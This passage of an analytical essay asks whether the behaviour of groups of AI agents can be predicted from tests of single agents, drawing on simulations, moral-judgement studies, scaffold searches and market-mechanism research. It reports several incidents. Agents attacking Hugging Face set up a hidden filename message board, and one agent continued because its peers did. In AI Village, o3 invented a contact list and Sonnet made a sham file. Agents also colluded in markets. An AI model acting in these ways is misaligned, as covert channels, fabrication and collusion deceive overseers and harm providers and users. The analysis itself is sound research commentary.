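Tilli cites *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) as an example of how a property can change an outcome. In one version of its simulation, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Whatever they leave doubles each month up to that limit, but fishing ends for good if the stock falls below five tons. Agents that first considered what would happen if everybody acted as they did kept the resource going significantly longer. Tilli's example of measuring a property is a set of questions that tests how well language models reason about decision theory. Neither study forecasts a group's behaviour from properties measured beforehand.

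Piatti and colleagues come closer to such a forecast elsewhere in the paper, where they report that models' ability to form beliefs about other agents had a correlation of 0.83 with how long a group's resource lasted. But the resource lasted less than two months on average for eight of the 13 models from 2024 and earlier in their main comparison. The correlation may therefore come largely from the gap between weak and strong models, which differ in many abilities at once. Another of their experiments shows that a single member can change a group's results. Groups of GPT-4o agents preserved the resource for the full 12 months in 53% of runs. This fell to 33% when a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined four of them after three months, even though the other four had the same model and instructions as before.

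In *The Science of Agent Networks*, the Cooperative AI Foundation itself lists the link between properties and outcomes among the unfinished research it wants to fund. It expects some groups to show goals or capabilities that nobody could predict by studying their members in isolation. Anderson goes further in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, also for the foundation, arguing that single-agent evaluations might in theory elicit the same worrying behaviour from one agent but cannot show how a larger swarm would develop.

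### The number of possible histories

The argument from complete rules works only if the tester knows how each rule responds to the histories that co-players will produce. The replay record for the simple bar rule contained attendances of 45 and 75, but 100 copies of the rule produced only 0 and 100, so the test covered none of the histories that the group produced. A tester who can read the rule can still work out how it responds to those histories, but a language model's rule has to be learned by sampling its responses.

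With 100 agents, attendance can take 101 values, from 0 to 100. An agent that remembers ten weeks of attendance can therefore face 101^10 histories, about 1.1 × 10^20. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 3.5 million years, so any real test can cover only a sample.

Histories made up of numbers are also easier to test than histories that contain messages. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, one of them used filenames to set up a hidden message board for the others. Anderson reports that another reasoned it should continue because its peers were continuing. A tester who showed these agents only their assigned task would have missed every history that contained such messages.

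Supporters of the view can reply that the tester needs to probe the agent only on the histories that the group will reach. Those histories depend on how the group behaves, but the tester can work them out step by step. Suppose 100 copies of one agent all see the same attendance figures. The tester probes the agent once to get its probability of going, uses that probability to draw an attendance figure, adds the figure to the history and probes again. A run of 100 weeks takes 100 probes. If each agent also remembers its own choices, their histories diverge, and the same run can take up to 10,000 probes, as many as letting the group play, because the tester is then running the group one member at a time.

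### Assumptions that shrink the problem

The number of histories falls sharply if agents ignore most of what they see.

| What the agent responds to | Number of different histories |
|---|---|
| Attendance in each of the last ten weeks, and whether it went itself | about 10^23 |
| Attendance in each of the last ten weeks | about 10^20 |
| Whether the bar was overloaded in each of the last ten weeks | 1,024 |
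| Average attendance over the last ten weeks | 1,001 |
| Last week's attendance | 101 |

Flint and colleagues could do their calculation because they assumed that agents have short memories. That is a bad assumption for agents that keep notes or read long logs. Such agents can notice and break longer cycles, as the people in Arthur's model did.

Relying on averages fails in a similar way. Ten weeks alternating between 0 and 100 guests have the same average as ten weeks of 50, but an agent that notices the alternation will respond differently to the two. Agents also respond to the average they observe, which can differ from the true average. De Marzo and colleagues point out that a minority can seem larger than it is by posting more than everyone else.

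If agents respond smoothly, so that similar histories lead to similar choices, a tester can try a few histories and estimate the responses to others. De Marzo and colleagues could do this because their agents became steadily more likely to choose an opinion as its support grew. The bar rule, however, has a jump. Someone who tested it only after weeks with 45 and 75 guests, and drew a straight line between the results, would expect half the people to go after a week with 60, but they all go. Smoothness also fails if a model responds differently when the same numbers are worded differently, which is one of Tilli's complaints about current agents.

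Even an accurate curve may hold for only one group size. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) found that, for most models, the majority's pull weakens once groups are large enough. If β fell from 2 to 1.2 as a group grew, the largest leaning at which the group could stay stuck on the opinion it doesn't prefer would fall from about 0.27 to 0.05. The group with h = 0.1 would then return to its preferred opinion, and a forecast based on the smaller group would be wrong.

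### What the view predicts that the others deny

If this view is right, someone who has tested each agent separately and knows the starting conditions can predict how a group will behave before it is assembled. The predictions should improve as the tests cover more of the interaction histories that arise in the group. Those who think the group itself must be tested expect a substantial error to remain, however much the tester learns about each agent separately.

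The view also predicts that replacing the agents while keeping the same game can change the outcome, and that the direction of the change can be predicted from individual measurements. The strongest version of the view that the shared situation decides the outcome implies that replacing the agents should make little difference. The groups that settled on "her" or "his" under identical rules count against that version. But each group contained copies of a single model, and the calculation has not yet been tested on a group that mixes models with different response rules.

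## The view that only the assembled system can be tested

Deployed agents often meet agents from other developers, so mixed groups whose behavior nobody has yet calculated in advance are common. Some researchers think testers should put the agents together with the tools and communication channels they will have in use, let them interact for many rounds, and measure the result, rather than try to work out what the group will do from its members.

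### How safe agents fail together

Suppose two shops sell the same product and each has a pricing agent. One agent always charges 2% less than the other shop's last price, to attract bargain hunters. The other always charges 5% more, because its customers pay for faster delivery. Both agents look harmless when tested against a record of stable prices, since neither sets a price more than 5% from the market price. But when they respond to each other, each round multiplies both shops' prices by 0.98 × 1.05 = 1.029. Prices rise by a third in ten rounds and to about 17 times their starting level in 100.

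The price growth depends on both agents' rules. If the cheaper shop undercut by 6%, prices would fall by about 1.3% a round, even with the other agent's rule unchanged. Under the original rules, the price rises by only 6% in the first two rounds, so even a test of both agents together would miss the problem if it stopped there.

Anyone who knew both rules could multiply the two numbers and foresee all of this, but language-model agents don't come with such numbers.

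*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts group failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Its seven risk factors include network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics and emergent agency, in which a group comes to act like a single agent. A tester who examines one agent alone cannot observe any of these four, because they occur among several agents.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, argues most directly that individually safe agents do not necessarily form a safe system. It adds that failures often need time to emerge, spread and grow, so question-and-answer tests will generally miss them. It recommends assembling the agents as they will be deployed and running them in a controlled environment over many rounds. It also recommends introducing faults, such as delayed replies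 or contradictory tool results, to see whether the group contains them or makes them worse.

One of its examples comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list.

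A single-agent test could have found o3's habit of inventing things. It is harder to test for how the other agents responded to the file, because the group produced the file. A tester could now show an agent an empty file with a convincing name, but few would have thought to do so beforehand.

The Gradient Institute's evidence also shows that single-agent tests can still contribute a lot. Many of the failures the institute describes begin with one agent's mistake, which then spreads or grows. It cites a study that traced about a third of failures in multi-agent systems to miscoordination between agents, so most had other causes. In another study, one agent planned, a second carried out the plan and a third criticised the work. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, so testing the planner alone would have been worthwhile.

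### The Lucas critique

Economists faced an earlier form of this problem when they used past behaviour to forecast the effects of new policies. In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that such forecasts fail because people change their behaviour when the rules they respond to change. His best-known example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In the decades after the Second World War, unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high. But if a government kept inflation high to reduce unemployment, workers and firms would come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, and the reduction in unemployment would disappear.

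The bar shows the problem in numbers. Let x_t be the number of guests above or below average in week t, and suppose that

x_t = ρx_(t−1) + a random change averaging zero.

The best forecast for next week is then ρ times this week's figure. If ρ is 0.8, a good forecaster who sees ten extra guests expects eight extra next week. That 0.8 depends on the attendance record as well as the forecaster, though a tester might conclude that this person always expects 80% of a crowd to return. If other people change their habits so that quiet weeks tend to follow busy ones, and ρ becomes −0.5, the same forecaster, after enough weeks to notice, will see ten extra guests and expect five fewer than average the next week.

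Lucas wanted economists to keep studying individuals, but to model what people want and know and derive their behaviour under each policy from that. The Cooperative AI Foundation's plan to measure agent properties has a similar aim. A complete response rule would also avoid his criticism, because it would include the forecaster's switch from 0.8 to −0.5 as a response to a longer history. His critique applies to testers who sample an agent's behaviour in one kind of environment and assume it will stay the same in another.

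### Moral judgements alone and in groups

Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025), in *MAEBE*, directly compared the answers language models give alone with those they give in groups. They used the Greatest Good Benchmark, a set of 90 moral statements that a model rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Each statement concerns either instrumental harm (whether it is acceptable to hurt some people for a greater good) or impartial beneficence (whether we owe strangers as much as we owe ourselves and those close to us).

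They also wrote a reversed version of each statement. For example, one original statement is that in a survival situation it is a duty to share food equally with a stranger, and the reversed version is that it is a duty to put one's own supply first. The rating scale is reversed too, so a model with a consistent view should choose the same number both times. Many models did not, and most models' scores on instrumental harm shifted a lot, sometimes from one side of neutral to the other. This makes it doubtful that the benchmark measures a stable moral view even in a single model.

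The six models were small or inexpensive ones from 2024 and early 2025. Each model rated every statement 12 times on its own. Erisken and colleagues then formed groups of six agents, using either six copies of one model or one copy of each model. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, saw everything the others wrote, and gave a one-sentence reason with each rating. In another arrangement, the agents communicated only through a supervisor, which summarised the others' views and encouraged agreement.

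Models working alone received the same instructions as models in groups, including being told that they were in a group. The first agent to speak in a group had not yet seen any other answers, and it rated the statements much as it did alone. This is good evidence that later shifts came from the interaction and not from a change in the instructions.

For groups of copies, the table gives the size of the shift, r, between ratings made alone and ratings in the last round. An r of 0 means no shift, and Erisken and colleagues treat values below 0.1 as small. The second column gives the share of responses in which the model changed its view because of the others, according to another language model that read its reasons.

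| Model | Responses showing peer pressure | Shift, original statements | Shift, reversed statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 62.8% | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7% | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.8% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.1% | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.3% | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.2% | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Most of these shifts are slight. Erisken and colleagues report statistically significant differences in two thirds of the 12 comparisons, but their figures show six clear differences and one borderline case. Even that count overstates the evidence, because their test treats the six final ratings in a group as independent, although the agents had usually just reached agreement.

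The largest shift was Llama's on the reversed statements. If we repeatedly drew one rating it made alone and one it made in a group, the same setting would have the higher rating about 71% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if there were no shift. But this comparison uses only 2,729 of a possible 6,480 group ratings. Llama often wrote that the group had already agreed and gave no rating. Gemini, which had the second-largest shift, often returned nothing. The missing ratings may account for part of both shifts.

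Ratings shifted further in mixed groups. On the original statements about instrumental harm, these groups' ratings differed from the combined ratings of the models alone by r = 0.42, or about 76% by the same measure. On the reversed versions of those statements, the difference disappeared. The shifts on impartial beneficence were 0.15 and 0.11. So averaging the six models' separate answers would have predicted the group's ratings well or badly depending on how the statements were worded.

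The evidence for peer pressure has a similar weakness. Erisken and colleagues instructed agents to consider the others' answers and allowed them to switch to a better-argued one. They also chose the instructions so that most groups would agree by the fourth round. Some of what they call peer pressure may therefore be obedience to the instructions. A supervisor told to talk agents out of their first answers raised the rate from 28.5% to 43.9%, while excessive agreement with the supervisor stayed at 0.3%.

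The table also shows that more peer pressure did not always mean a larger shift. Claude cited the others most often but hardly moved, while Gemini moved more even though it almost never cited them. A likely reason is that copies of Claude started with similar opinions, so following one another changed little. In a mixed group, the same tendency could shift opinions much more.

The study therefore counts against predicting a group's behavior from the answers its members give when asked alone. It does not rule out predicting the group from how each member responds to others' answers, because Erisken and colleagues, unlike De Marzo and colleagues, never tested a single agent by showing it invented answers from others.

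We also learn little from it about agents that compete for space. In a discussion, an agent loses nothing by adopting the others' answer, and peer pressure can end a disagreement about morals. At the bar, the same tendency to agree would do harm, because a forecast that all the agents share turns out wrong when they act on it.

### Groups that are safer than their members

If agents can behave differently together than alone, they can also behave better. Rosser and Foerster (2025) searched for such groups in *AgentBreeder*. They worked with scaffolds, which are programs that divide a task among several calls to a language model and combine the results. Starting from seven scaffolds designed by people, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write new ones by changing or merging those that best combined safety with ability. They ran the search three times, each time for 20 generations of ten scaffolds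 and with a different test of ability.

The safety score was the share of safe answers to 250 benchmark prompts meant to elicit harmful replies. A system could score well by refusing everything, so the tests also covered whether it still answered ordinary questions well.

| Arrangement | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One agent reasoning step by step | 29.2% | 86.8% |
| Several agents with assigned roles | 18.0% | 85.6% |
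| Several agents debating | 36.4% | 86.4% |
| Safest of the seven starting scaffolds | 40.8% | 85.2% |
| Evolved with a reading test | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Evolved with a general knowledge test | 84.4% | 76.0% |
| Evolved with a science test | 49.2% | 86.8% |

The three evolved scaffolds have an average safety score of 73.2%, which is 79.4% higher than the safest starting scaffold's score and two and a half times the single agent's. Another evolved scaffold scored 95.2%, but Rosser and Foerster excluded it because it refused so much that its helpfulness fell to 49.6%.

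In a separate search that rewarded unsafe answers, the worst scaffold gave unsafe answers 81.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the single agent. Rosser and Foerster suggest that scaffolding may be more likely to weaken a model's safety than to strengthen it, but the margins of error on these two figures overlap. The scaffold with the best reading score in that search gave unsafe answers 26.0% of the time. Some of the variation comes from the measurement, since the scaffold with assigned roles gave safe answers 18.0% of the time in one experiment and 53.6% in the other, on what was supposed to be the same set of questions.

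These results show that a group can be much safer than one agent, but not that groups usually are, because Rosser and Foerster selected the scaffolds for safety. When they rewarded ability alone, safety improved only modestly. Each scaffold also used a single model, and its parts worked towards one answer. Rival agents from different companies might behave quite differently.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares six models answering largely the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. It argues that a model's safety may not carry over from one configuration to another. It cites an earlier study of embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment. Across the 750 tasks in that study, the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did. This supports testing an agent in the form people will use, even when it works alone.

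### Too many systems to test

The main objection to testing assembled systems is that each test covers only one configuration. If testers can fill seven seats from ten models, and models can repeat, the number of different groups is

(10 + 7 − 1)! / (7! × 9!) = 11,440.

Erisken and colleagues' design uses 90 statements, 12 repetitions and four rounds, so one group of seven would produce 30,240 answers. All 11,440 possible groups would produce about 346 million, compared with 10,800 for testing the ten models individually. An eleventh model would add 8,008 groups. If users could give each of the original ten models either a selfish or a public-spirited instruction, there would be 657,800 groups, before anyone varied the tools, the order of speaking or who could talk to whom.

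Defenders of this view reply that testers can sample the configurations people are likely to deploy, and repeat the tests as those change, rather than test every possible group. If testers draw 300 groups at random from those in use, run each once and see no failure, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such runs would fail, however many groups are possible, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05.

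The reply is convincing for common failures but weaker for rare and serious ones, since a failure rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 100 failures in 10,000 runs. The sample must also resemble actual use, and the test must run long enough for slow failures to appear. The Lucas critique also applies, because a group that behaved well under one set of market rules may behave differently under another.

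The Gradient Institute acknowledges that agents and the links between them can change during use, and that repeated runs add to the cost of testing. Current methods therefore rely on simplified simulations, which differ widely from the systems that later operate. Even when testers run an assembled group in a sandbox, they are still using the results to predict how a different system will behave.

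When agents belong to different organisations, no organisation can assemble the whole system, because it has no access to the others' agents. The Gradient Institute recommends that organisations with a shared agreement test their agents together in a common environment. Where that is impossible, a developer can test its own agent against a range of plausible stand-ins for the other agents. The Gradient Institute considers this less valid than joint testing, because the result depends on how well the developer has guessed what the other agents are like.

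## The view that the shared situation matters more than the agents

On the third view, facts about the situation the agents share predict joint behaviour better than tests of the agents do. The owner of a charging station, for example, knows how many chargers it has, roughly how many cars arrive, what a charge costs and whether drivers can see the queue. A developer may know such facts without access to the other agents and before anyone deploys one, and the facts stay true when a developer replaces one model with another. The classic example of the situation mattering more than the agents is Gode and Sunder's market, which worked well even with random bidders.

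### Computing the loss in advance

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, tested a formula that uses only such facts. Nine agents each had one job to finish and chose between two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs a round and server B two. Every agent had seen a record showing that A was working. If all the agents choose A, the number of jobs they lose needlessly is

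G = min(n, h(a + b)) − min(n, ha),

where n is the number of jobs, a and b are the two capacities, and h is the number of rounds left. The first term is what both servers could finish in time, and the second is what A could finish alone. Ezaki and colleagues ran 24 groups of each model in four settings.

| Setting | Predicted loss | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine jobs, capacities 6 and 2, one round left | 8 − 6 = 2 | 2 | 1.96 |
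| A's capacity cut to 3 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Only six jobs | 6 − 6 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two rounds left | 9 − 9 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction was exact for Haiku, which chose A every time. Luna lost less than predicted when A was small, because it sent about 9% of its requests elsewhere.

The formula assumes that every agent picks A, and whether they do depends on the agents. If six jobs remain and all six agents pick B instead, they finish two jobs and lose four. In a separate test of the first setting, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent about two thirds of its requests to the smaller server. Its groups finished 4.88 jobs on average, compared with 6 for Haiku.

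### Seven small models and one resource

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) makes the bolder claim that the ratio of capacity to group size (C/N) alone determines whether more sophisticated agents help or harm the group. In the experiment, seven agents repeatedly compete for a resource that can serve between one and six of them, like electric cars at a charging station. The agents run on small, old language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters. They have no information about the capacity or the size of the group.

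Each model receives recent demand as a string of digits, such as "3,1,2,4,". A language model assigns a probability to everything that could come next, and Johnson's program reads off the probabilities of the digits 0 to 7. Suppose the capacity is 2 and the model gives 10% to 0, 20% to 1 and 30% to 2. The program adds these up to get p_LLM, the probability that the next round will not be overloaded, which here is 60%.

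The program then applies the agent's disposition p, a number between 0 and 1:

probability of a request = p × p_LLM + (1 − p)(1 − p_LLM).

An agent with p = 1, a follower, requests the resource with probability 60%. An agent with p = 0, an anti-follower, requests it with probability 40%, and one with p = 0.5 always requests it with probability 50%. As in the four-person bar, an agent gains a point for each right choice and loses one for each wrong choice.

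Johnson compares five levels of sophistication.

| Level | Models | Disposition | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | identical | fixed | no |
| 2 | identical | adapts to results | no |
| 3 | diverse | fixed at 1 | no |
| 4 | diverse | adapts to results | no |
| 5 | diverse | adapts to results | yes |

At level 5, agents build up loyalty to a group when it does well, and defect to a group with a more similar disposition when their loyalty runs low. Johnson calculated the first two levels mathematically. For the other three, he ran 500-round simulations with 20 random seeds at each capacity and discarded the first 50 rounds of each.

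When capacity was below four, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 the most. At four or above, levels 4 and 5 did best, with almost no overloads when the resource was plentiful. The curves cross near C/N = 0.5, and Johnson also reports a crossover there for groups of 11 and 15. Grouping had mixed effects. With 15 agents, it cut overloads by 11.9 percentage points at C/N = 0.40 but added 8.9 points at 0.67.

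Johnson therefore advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging points to give all the cars the same cheap software, and a city with five charging points to invest in diverse models that learn.

### Does the capacity ratio explain the crossover?

Level 1 has an advantage over the other levels. Johnson's list of levels describes it as seven identical language models, but his methods section replaces them with the capacity-matching baseline, which makes requests with probability C/N, so average demand equals capacity. At the other levels, the program also uses C to turn forecasts into choices, but nothing sets average demand equal to capacity.

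That difference alone can produce a crossover. The table gives the share of rounds with an overload for four imaginary groups of seven agents. The first group is level 1. In the other three, every agent requests half the time, whatever the capacity. These three groups differ only in whether each agent tosses its own coin, agents share a coin within subgroups of three, three and one, or all seven share a single coin.

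| Capacity | Level 1 | Seven separate coins | Groups of 3, 3 and 1 | One group of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% | 75% | 50% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% | 25% | 50% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% | 13% | 50% |

Seven agents that each flip their own coin do worse than level 1 when capacity is three or less and better when it is four or more, so this ranking also reverses near C/N = 0.5. These agents don't forecast, differ from one another or learn.

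Johnson's agents resemble them for a simple reason. Their dispositions start at even intervals from 0 to 1, so the seven values add up to 3.5. If every model gave the same p_LLM, expected demand would be

3.5 × p_LLM + 3.5 × (1 − p_LLM) = 3.5,

whatever the models forecast and whatever the capacity. The real models give different forecasts and the dispositions move, so this is only approximate. But Johnson reports that average demand at level 5 stayed at around three to four even when there was room for more. (The calculation does not cover level 3, where every disposition is 1.) The crossover near one half may thus owe as much to how Johnson set up the agents as to the resource.

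Johnson explains the effect of grouping through the variance of demand. If the members of a group of size n always act together, and request with probability q independently of other groups, the group adds q(1 − q)n² to the variance. At level 5, the agents usually split into three followers, three anti-followers and one loner. The squared group sizes add up to 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, compared with 7² = 49 for a single herd. Johnson argues that this lower variance means fewer overloads when the resource is scarce.

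The table contradicts this if average demand stays at 3.5. At a capacity of one, the single herd has the largest variance and the fewest overloads of the three coin-tossing groups. Demand fits within that capacity only when it falls far below its average, which happens half the time with the single herd because the whole herd stays away. Smaller variance does limit how large an overload can get, but Johnson counts how often overloads happen.

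His other explanation, that the crossover comes where the opposing groups first fit inside the capacity, is more plausible. Followers tend to hold back when anti-followers request, so their choices are opposed rather than independent. If the two groups of three cancelled out exactly, demand would always be three or four, which would always exceed a capacity of one or two and never exceed a capacity of four or more.

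At a capacity of one, level 5 overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, while its followers won 84.2% of theirs. Johnson describes this as individuals profiting from collective failure. But an agent also wins by staying away from an overloaded resource, and only 8.5% of rounds had no overload. So in at least 75.7% of rounds, a follower won by not using the resource, which for an electric car would mean not charging.

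The overload rate also does not measure waste. Agents that never requested anything would score perfectly at every capacity. With five charging points and demand of three or four, one or two points stand empty in a typical round.

The ratio is also not always known in advance, so someone has to keep counting the cars and updating the software. If 14 cars turn up at the two charging points instead of 7, and each still requests with probability 2/7, the overload rate rises from 32% to 81%.

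The experiment provides even less evidence about the "intelligence" in its title. Johnson never updates the models' weights, so learning changes only the disposition. A program outside the models forms the groups, and Johnson leaves open whether agents would form such groups on their own. He argues that small models suit cheap devices, and cites work with Mori in which larger models also did badly.

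### Changing the rules

If the situation matters most, a provider should be able to improve the outcome by changing the rules but not the agents. Arthur's bar could not do this, but in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026), the bar sets its own prices, offering discounts on quiet nights and charging more when it expects a crowd. It learns how customers respond while the customers learn about prices and crowds.

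Prices are transfers from customers to the bar, so they improve total welfare only if they bring attendance closer to the best level. A bar that maximises profit may charge so much that too few people come. Prices can also cause new swings in attendance. A large discount fills the bar, people have a bad evening and stay away, and the bar responds with another discount. Polenakis and colleagues offer a framework without simulations or data, and they assume, without proof, that learning settles down.

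Choosing the right price also requires facts about the customers. Suppose 100 people value an evening out at amounts spread evenly between $0 and $10. At a price of $4, about 60 of them come. If the customers are instead 100 copies of one agent that values the evening at $5, all of them come at a price just below $5 and none come at a price just above it.

Some rules come with a mathematical guarantee. In the Kelly mechanism for sharing network capacity, each user pays what they bid and receives capacity in proportion to that bid. The unit price is the total of the bids divided by the capacity. *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (Johari and Tsitsiklis, 2004) proves that when users sharing a single resource take into account how their own bids affect the price, the total value they get from it is still at least 3/4 of the maximum.

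A limiting case shows where the 3/4 comes from. Suppose the capacity is 1, one large user values each unit at 1, and very many small users value each unit at 1/2. A user who values a unit at v and holds a share s bids until v(1 − s) equals the price, because a higher bid also raises the price of the share they already hold. Each small user holds almost nothing, so the price is 1/2, and the large user stops at s = 1/2. The total value is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, compared with 1 if the large user got everything.

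This is the best evidence for the third view, since the provider can rely on the floor without measuring how much each user values capacity. But it assumes that the users reach an equilibrium, and how far above the floor they end up also depends on how they reason about the price. If the large user took the price as given, it would keep buying until the price reached 1 and would get all the capacity. Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2005), in *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game: The Case of Elastic Supply*, note that this kind of pricing can be fully efficient if users do not anticipate their effect on prices.

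### Language models in the same games

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents based on Gemini Pro play the Kelly game. In their two-agent example, the whole resource is worth 2 to each agent. At the Nash equilibrium, each bids 0.5, gets half the resource and has a net payoff of 0.5. When the prompt told agents to maximise their payoff in the current round only, they played best responses and reached this equilibrium.

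Another prompt explained that if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, their shares would stay the same and they would all save money. It told agents to signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids from the other agent and punish high ones. The agents then moved close to the best joint payoff. If both bid 0.1, each keeps 0.9. The mechanism and payoffs had not changed, so the instructions caused the change in bidding.

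Yao and colleagues call this the social optimum, but that leaves out the provider. Two agents that value the resource equally get a total value of 2 from it at either pair of bids, which is the maximum that the 3/4 bound refers to. The agents' extra 0.8 comes entirely from the provider, whose revenue drops from 1 to 0.2, so from the provider's side this looks like collusion.

In their other game, a form of Cournot competition, agents choose quantities and the price equals the total quantity. An agent that values each unit at 15 and takes x units earns 15x − xX, where X is the total. With two agents, each takes 5 units in equilibrium and earns 25. If each took 3.75, each would earn about 28.1. In one run, the agents started at 5 and reached 3.75 in the fifth round. Cooperation broke down again as the last round approached.

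Groups of more than two agents also cooperated when they could see one another's individual choices. When they saw only the total, they behaved erratically, even though the total is all an agent needs to calculate its payoff. A forecast based on payoffs alone would not predict this difference.

In *A Scalable Network Resource Allocation Mechanism With Bounded Efficiency Loss* (2006), Johari and Tsitsiklis used Cournot games to show that the efficiency loss of a related mechanism is also bounded, at no more than one third when the marginal cost of capacity rises linearly. Yao and colleagues misstate this limit as a loss of at least 33%.

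Rules with penalties can change behaviour where instructions fail. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) used a Cournot market with several products, in which language-model agents can collude by dividing the products between them. They compared a market without extra rules, one in which the prompt prohibited collusion, and one with published rules and automatic sanctions for evidence of coordination. Across 90 runs of each, severe collusion fell from 50% without extra rules to 5.6% with sanctions. Prohibiting collusion in the prompt did not reliably reduce it. The six pairings of models included agents from different providers, which makes the result more convincing than one from copies of a single model. However, the designers knew from earlier experiments how such agents collude and built the sanctions to detect that pattern.

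Better rules can also make up for weaker models when agents share a goal. In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026), agents had to combine 16 clues to find the right one of 12 answers. One set of rules divided all the clues among four agents and had their reports checked and pooled in a shared table. With these rules, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was 58 percentage points more accurate than one with 70 billion without them, using the same number of model calls. When the rules gave three agents only two clues each, accuracy fell to 26%. Han designed each task around a failure that good rules could repair, so the size of the gain does not carry over to other tasks. The advantage also disappeared when a stronger model could do the same work itself.

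### The same situation with different agents

The rules often fix the range of possible outcomes and leave the agents to determine where in the range the group ends up. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, measured this with two identical roads. A road takes 20 minutes plus 80 times the share of drivers who use it. If a share p takes the first road, the average journey lasts

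60 + 160(p − ½)² minutes,

so it must be between 60 and 100 minutes, whoever is driving.

Ezaki and colleagues gave 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini a daily tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, and the copies' journeys averaged 64 minutes. When the researchers added one sentence warning that many other drivers would see the tip and might crowd that road, the average rose to 95 minutes. Supporters of the third view can count this result in their favour, because a message that everyone receives is part of the situation.

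But the effect of the message depended on who read it. The same warning added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Groups of 20 people who received the tip and the warning averaged 61.8 minutes. Someone who knew the roads, the number of drivers and the wording of the message, but not who was driving, could still have been wrong about the average time by more than half an hour.

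How a system displays past results also affects how agents behave. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, gave language-model agents eight different descriptions of the history of a routing game. The agents played closer to equilibrium when they saw a summary instead of a full transcript, and when they saw how much better the best route would have been instead of their raw payoff. They also played closer to equilibrium when they saw less about the other agents' choices.

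A description of the shared situation that synchronizes agents running on one model may not synchronize agents running on another. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), agents on a circle read a description of the others' positions and then moved forward, moved back or stayed put. Every group of GPT agents synchronized when given numerical summaries, and none did when given histograms. With Claude, the result was reversed when the agents influenced one another more strongly. An operator who wants to keep agents from synchronizing would therefore need to know which model they run on before choosing a format.

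## Whether adapting agents settle into a stable pattern

The Kelly mechanism's efficiency guarantee holds only if its users reach an equilibrium. If learning agents reliably reach one, an analyst can calculate it and skip much of the testing. If their behavior keeps cycling or wandering, the group never reaches the equilibrium, so there is more reason to test the agents together.

There is good reason to expect agents that compete for space to settle. In a congestion game, each option gets worse as more agents choose it. Every such game has a potential, a single function of everyone's choices that falls whenever one agent switches to an option that is better for it. If only a few agents switch at a time, the potential therefore keeps falling until no agent can gain by switching. But if many switch at once, they can overshoot and raise the potential. For one widely used learning rule, we can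 calculate how large a step agents can take before they overshoot.

### The multiplicative weights rule

Suppose 100 cars choose between two roads every day. A trip on the wide road takes 0.4 minutes multiplied by the number of cars on it, and a trip on the narrow road takes 0.6 minutes multiplied by the number on it. With 60 cars on the wide road and 40 on the narrow one, both trips take 24 minutes. This split is the equilibrium and also has the lowest total travel time.

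Every driver takes the wide road with the same probability x. At the end of each day, all drivers learn how long each road took and update their probabilities with the multiplicative weights rule. They multiply the probability of each road by (1 − ε)^(travel time), where the learning rate ε is between 0 and 1, then rescale the two results to add up to 1. This makes them less likely to take the slower road the next day.

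Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*, worked out what happens when everybody learns this way. They assume a crowd so large that the share of cars on the wide road equals x exactly. Let N be the number of cars, and α and β the minutes that each car adds to the wide and narrow roads, in units that make α + β = 1. The roads then cost αNx and βN(1 − x), and the next day's share is

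x′ = x(1 − ε)^(αNx) / [x(1 − ε)^(αNx) + (1 − x)(1 − ε)^(βN(1 − x))].

Dividing the top and bottom by (1 − ε)^(αNx) leaves a single power of 1 − ε, with the exponent βN(1 − x) − αNx, or N(β − x). The roads cost the same when x = β, so β is also the equilibrium share, which we can call b. With a = N ln(1/(1 − ε)), the rule becomes

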